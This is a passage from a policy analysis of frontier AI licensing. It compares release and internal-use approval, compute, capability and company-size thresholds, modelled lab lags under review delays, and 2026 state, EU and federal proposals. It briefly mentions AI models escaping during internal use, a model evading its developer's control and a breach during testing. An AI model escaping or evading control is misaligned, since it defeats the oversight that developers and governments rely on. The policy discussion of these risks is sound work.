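A leader-only duty with compensation also lets the government penalise or reward a single company, which a common limit on computing power does not. Officials could choose a capability test that ranks a disfavoured lab first, or give a friendly lab a generous contract. This would be harder if an independent body set the test and the payment before anyone knew which lab would lead.

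## Licensing only models at the frontier

Frontier licensing requires a lab to get official approval before it trains, uses or releases a model above a set threshold. This lets a government regulate powerful systems without singling out one lab. The rule applies to every lab in the country, but only the few near the frontier need approval.

### What needs approval, and on what evidence

Requiring a licence to release a model reduces a lab's lead much less than requiring one to use it internally. Suppose a lab takes six months to build a model and the regulator takes three to review it. If only release needs approval, the lab can use the new model in its own research during the review, so it still builds one every six months. Customers get each model three months late, but the lab's lead in capability doesn't change. A release licence reduces misuse of released models but doesn't address the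 risk that a model escapes during internal use, as OpenAI's did in July.

If internal use needs approval too, the lab has to wait or keep using older models, which slows its research. A licence to train comes earliest, before the model exists, so the regulator has to judge the model from the lab's plans and security and the behaviour of earlier models.

Amodei's principles for a federal law apply to all of these acts. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, companies would assess the risks before they trained a model or used it internally, and the government could block models it considered unsafe. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that government agencies or licensed third parties would run the tests. The tests could lead to a halt in training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain limits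 without matching progress in safeguards. Such a rule would in effect require a licence.

The evidence could be a fixed list of test results or a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A lab might argue that its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, or that its safeguards would prevent one even if the model tried to cause it. A safety case can address dangers that no standard test covers, but the regulator has to use more judgement. Two labs with similar models might therefore wait very different lengths of time for a licence, and when the domestic margin is about seven weeks, that difference could decide which lab leads.

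A licence also puts the burden of proof on the developer, who cannot proceed with a model until it is approved. Under an emergency power, the developer can proceed unless the government can show that the model is dangerous.

### Training compute, capability or company size

Most American proposals set the threshold by training compute, which a regulator can know before a model exists. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

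In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued against thresholds of this kind. Their main example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ operations in training. They also list cases in which nobody agrees which operations to count, such as when a lab uses one model to generate training data for another, restarts a failed run from an earlier checkpoint, or has a licensed model discover a design so efficient that its successor needs no licence. A legislature could set a rule for each case, but labs would have reason to exploit the rules, and regulators would have to audit training closely to stop them.

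Such a threshold can miss a model that is more capable than one it covers. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, a licence requirement for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have covered Grok 4 but not GPT-5, which scored higher.

The level of capability that a fixed compute threshold corresponds to also rises as methods improve. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given level every year. If lab A reaches that level with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, a follower that gets there six months later needs only about 0.85 × 10²⁶ and falls below the threshold. To keep the same level of capability under licence, the government would have to lower the threshold every year.

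A threshold based on measured capability is closer to what the government cares about. But a lab can't measure a model's capability until it has trained the model, so this threshold suits a licence for use or release better than one for training. Current measurements are also too imprecise to show whether a model near the threshold is above or below it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead apply the rules to large developers, identified by their yearly spending on AI research or computing power. They count between five and ten such firms in the United States. A regulator could look at everything a company does, including how it guards its research secrets and whether insiders could sabotage its safety systems. They leave open how strict the duties should be, so their proposal could support a licence or much lighter requirements.

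A size threshold can miss a small company with unusually good methods, so some proposals combine tests. Anthropic's framework applies only to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Each condition a law adds reduces the number of labs it covers and makes it easier for a follower to remain outside it.

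### The same licence with three thresholds

Suppose lab A takes six months to build each step in capability and then waits three months for approval, during which it can't start the next step. Lab B, in the same country, is six months behind. Lab C, abroad, is 12 months behind and needs no approval. All three build at the same speed and learn nothing from each other.

A fixed threshold at A's present level requires every lab to get approval for each step beyond it. A moving threshold covers only systems better than the best one already approved, so B needs no approval for a level that A has reached. A developer-based licence covers every new model from a large company, so B needs approval even to reach A's present level. The table shows the month in which each lab can use each step.

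| Steps beyond A's present system | A | B, fixed threshold | B, moving threshold | B, developer-based | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| 1 | 9 | 15 | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 18 | 24 | 18 | 27 | 24 |
| 3 | 27 | 33 | 27 | 36 | 30 |
| 4 | 36 | 42 | 36 | 45 | 36 |

If the licensing threshold is fixed, B stays six months behind, as it does under any duty tied to a level of capability. If the threshold moves, B catches up after 18 months, as it did when a safety duty applied only to the leader. After that, both labs need approval because both are trying to beat the best approved system.

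C catches up with A after 36 months under every version, because they all slow the country's best lab by the same amount. C catches up with B sooner, after 24 months under the fixed threshold and 18 months under the developer-based licence.

Under the fixed threshold, A stays six months ahead, but its lead in capability shrinks because it now makes only two thirds of a step in that time. If the government dropped the licence, B would be behind by three to six months of development at full speed, depending on which lab was waiting for approval that day. The developer-based licence keeps B a full step behind, as a rate limit would, provided B is large enough for the rule to cover it.

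By month 36, A has spent 12 months waiting for approval, which is exactly the lead it had over C. If C's speed never changes, every month of review costs a month of the national margin. The formula for a leader-only duty applies here too: a foreign lab G months behind draws level after G(b + d)/d months, where b is the building time for each step and d is the length of the review. AI Futures Project's range of four to eight months for the American lead gives much less time than the example:

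| Length of review | C starts 4 months behind | 8 months behind | 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 28 months | 56 months | 84 months |
| 2 months | 16 months | 32 months | 48 months |
| 3 months | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
| 6 months | 8 months | 16 months | 24 months |

These times are too short if C depends on American models for much of its progress. Under the diffusion estimates used earlier, C would never catch a leader working at two thirds of full speed, which is A's pace with a three-month review.

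Many real thresholds would be updated at intervals, such as once a year, and would act as fixed thresholds between updates. In the example, B finishes building its first step beyond A's present system at month 12. If the regulator raises the threshold to A's latest approved system that day, B skips its review and its lag falls from six months to three.

With a fixed threshold, the regulator has to review more and more models that are no longer at the frontier as followers reach it. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would divert scarce expertise from the most dangerous systems. A moving threshold keeps the workload small by exempting followers from review, but that exemption also erodes the leader's advantage.

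### When approval speeds up or never comes

A regulator will probably review the second model of a kind faster than the first, because it already has the tests and knows what to look for. Suppose A's reviews always take three months and B's take one. B then gains two months on A at every step and catches up after 27 months, even though the threshold is fixed.

B gains less if experience also speeds up A's reviews. If A's first review takes three months and every later review of either lab's models takes one, B's lag falls from six months to four and stays there. If B trailed by 47 days, the recent median margin, it would apply while the regulator was still reviewing A's model. If the regulator decided both cases together, B's lag would disappear after one round.

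The regulator could protect the leader by making B wait the full three months anyway. The delay would be hard to justify if the regulator had nothing left to check, although B could use the time for its own safety work.

If the regulator refuses every system beyond A's present one, the licence becomes a cap. B catches up with A at month 6, and C catches up at month 12 and then moves ahead. If the regulator refuses only A's model, and A needs six more months to fix the problem while B passes on its first attempt, A and B both have an approved system at month 15. A still loses its lead, but to a lab whose safety work was good enough to pass, and this is the only outcome in the example that rewards a follower for being careful.

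The default when the regulator is late matters nearly as much. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, would let a company release its model without penalty if the government missed its deadline. That limits how much of its lead the country loses, but an understaffed agency would let models through unexamined. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, has the opposite default. It would pause advanced development until a new federal department was fully staffed and had set its safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Under that rule, slow hiring would hold back every American lab.

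### What existing rules require

No measure in the table below requires a developer to get approval before training or releasing a frontier model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, compares the state and European rules and covers events up to June 2026.

| Measure | Date | Main demands on developers | Outside evaluation or audit | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for models with systemic risk | Enacted June 2024 | Assess and reduce risks, protect the model, report incidents | Not compulsory in the Act | No |
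| California's SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Publish a safety protocol, report incidents within 72 hours | Optional, with the same disclosure | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Approved by June 2026 | Similar to California and New York | Compulsory | No |
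| White House Accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Internal controls and a team to check them | Promised, but voluntary | No |

The EU has lower compute thresholds than the American states and can also designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. CSIS concludes that the EU rules cover more models and a wider set of harms than any current state law. The American laws focus on catastrophes, which they define as events that cause more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

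These laws mainly require documents, tests and reports, so they add little delay and leave both margins almost unchanged. Compulsory audits could take longer, but a lab can still build its next model during an audit unless the law makes it wait for the result.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence provides for more internal oversight than the state laws but weaker enforcement. President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Gan describes four layers of checks: internal controls on a model's capabilities and alignment, a team that makes sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which may raise questions under competition law. The accord sets no penalties, doesn't require companies to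 publish audit results, and has no provisions on the speed of development.

In Gan's model of racing labs, the accord doesn't slow anyone down because each lab still chooses its own pace. A law making the accord's four layers compulsory wouldn't change that. Audits might persuade labs to do more safety work, but even with a quarter of all computing power devoted to safety, racing labs in the model face a 54% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would cut that to about 4%.

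### Federal bills at the end of 2026

Members of Congress have proposed everything from a true licence to a power that the government could use only in an emergency.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in late September, comes closest to the full form of frontier licensing. Companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models and separate approval before deployment, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The House version sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and the head of the new department would adjust it each year. The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* calls this an "adaptable and rolling threshold". Trailing labs could escape the licence if officials raised the threshold as frontier training runs grew, but they would face the same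 demands the leader had faced if officials lowered it as methods improved.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, is narrower. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological threats, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Companies would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before deploying a model, but could deploy it if the agency missed its deadline. Since the bill covers release, a lab could keep using the model for research during the review and would lose little of its lead.

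Other proposals rely on intervention after a danger appears:

| Proposal | Who it covers | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (introduced 23 July) | Developers that train models above 10²⁶ operations, with duties that depend on their size | Suspend development, deployment or internal use if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act (introduced 23 July) | Systems that cost over $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million the year before | Order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents |
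| Anthropic's draft bill (reported 16 October) | The largest developers | Ask a federal judge to halt a model |
| OpenAI's blueprint (2 June) | The most capable models | Evaluate models before release and recommend changes, but not block them |

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act's emergency power. An order under it could stop one lab and leave its competitors free, so a leader could lose its margin much faster than it would under a licence. The Kill Switch Act covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents in structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It therefore might not cover a case like the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test of an unreleased model. The revenue condition could also leave out a newly released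 flagship, which would have had no sales the year before.

Anthropic's draft would set the highest bar for intervention. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would need to show that a disaster was foreseeable and imminent, with damage above $1 billion or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Amodei's essay six weeks later seems to go further, since its proposal would let the authorities block a model whose safeguards had fallen behind its capabilities.

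In September, senators were considering another approach, which would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a power to stop unsafe models as part of the same negotiations. This approach would put more of the burden of proof on developers without requiring a licence for every frontier model.

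None of these proposals had become law by early December, and any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January will have to start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House but not to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. If every member voted, Democrats would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans to override a veto. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), new rules are likely to get some Republican support, but Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. A strict licence is therefore much less likely during this presidency than audits or a short review.

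### Whether voluntary review hardens into licensing

Opponents of licensing may object even to voluntary review, because companies that routinely show their models to the government could easily end up having to wait for its permission. Events in 2026 partly support this concern. After Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos in April, the White House considered a review that would hold models back until developers had proved them safe. The executive order that followed on 2 June only invited companies to give the government access for up to 30 days, and it stated that it authorised no mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Within six months, the American AI Security Act proposed a compulsory review with the same basic period. The accord's text also says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

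The states have mostly moved the other way. Lawmakers in New York and California included mandatory outside evaluations in their bills but removed them before the governors signed. California's earlier SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, was vetoed, and CSIS found that none of the newer state bills it examined in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan revived that requirement. OpenAI publicly argued for licensing in 2023, but in its 2026 blueprint it instead proposes mandatory evaluations by CAISI, with the company deciding whether to release the model. Pressure to make a review stricter seems to come more from new dangers and incidents than from the review's existence.

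OpenAI's proposal would still make it easier to turn CAISI's recommendations into conditions of release. Once CAISI had the staff, the tests and a legal right to see every major model before release, Congress could make the change with a short amendment. People who think the government may soon need to stop a dangerous model will see this as an advantage, but it gives those who distrust the government with that power a reason to oppose the evaluations now. A lab that shares their distrust might show voluntary reviewers as little as it can.

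The government can still restrict a lab that doesn't need a licence. On 12 June it used export rules to bar people who aren't US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, and CNA reports that Anthropic had to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The suspension lasted over 40% of the median domestic margin and affected only one company. A licence with published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal would give the government a more regular power over frontier models, but would also make it harder to stop one lab and leave its rivals alone.
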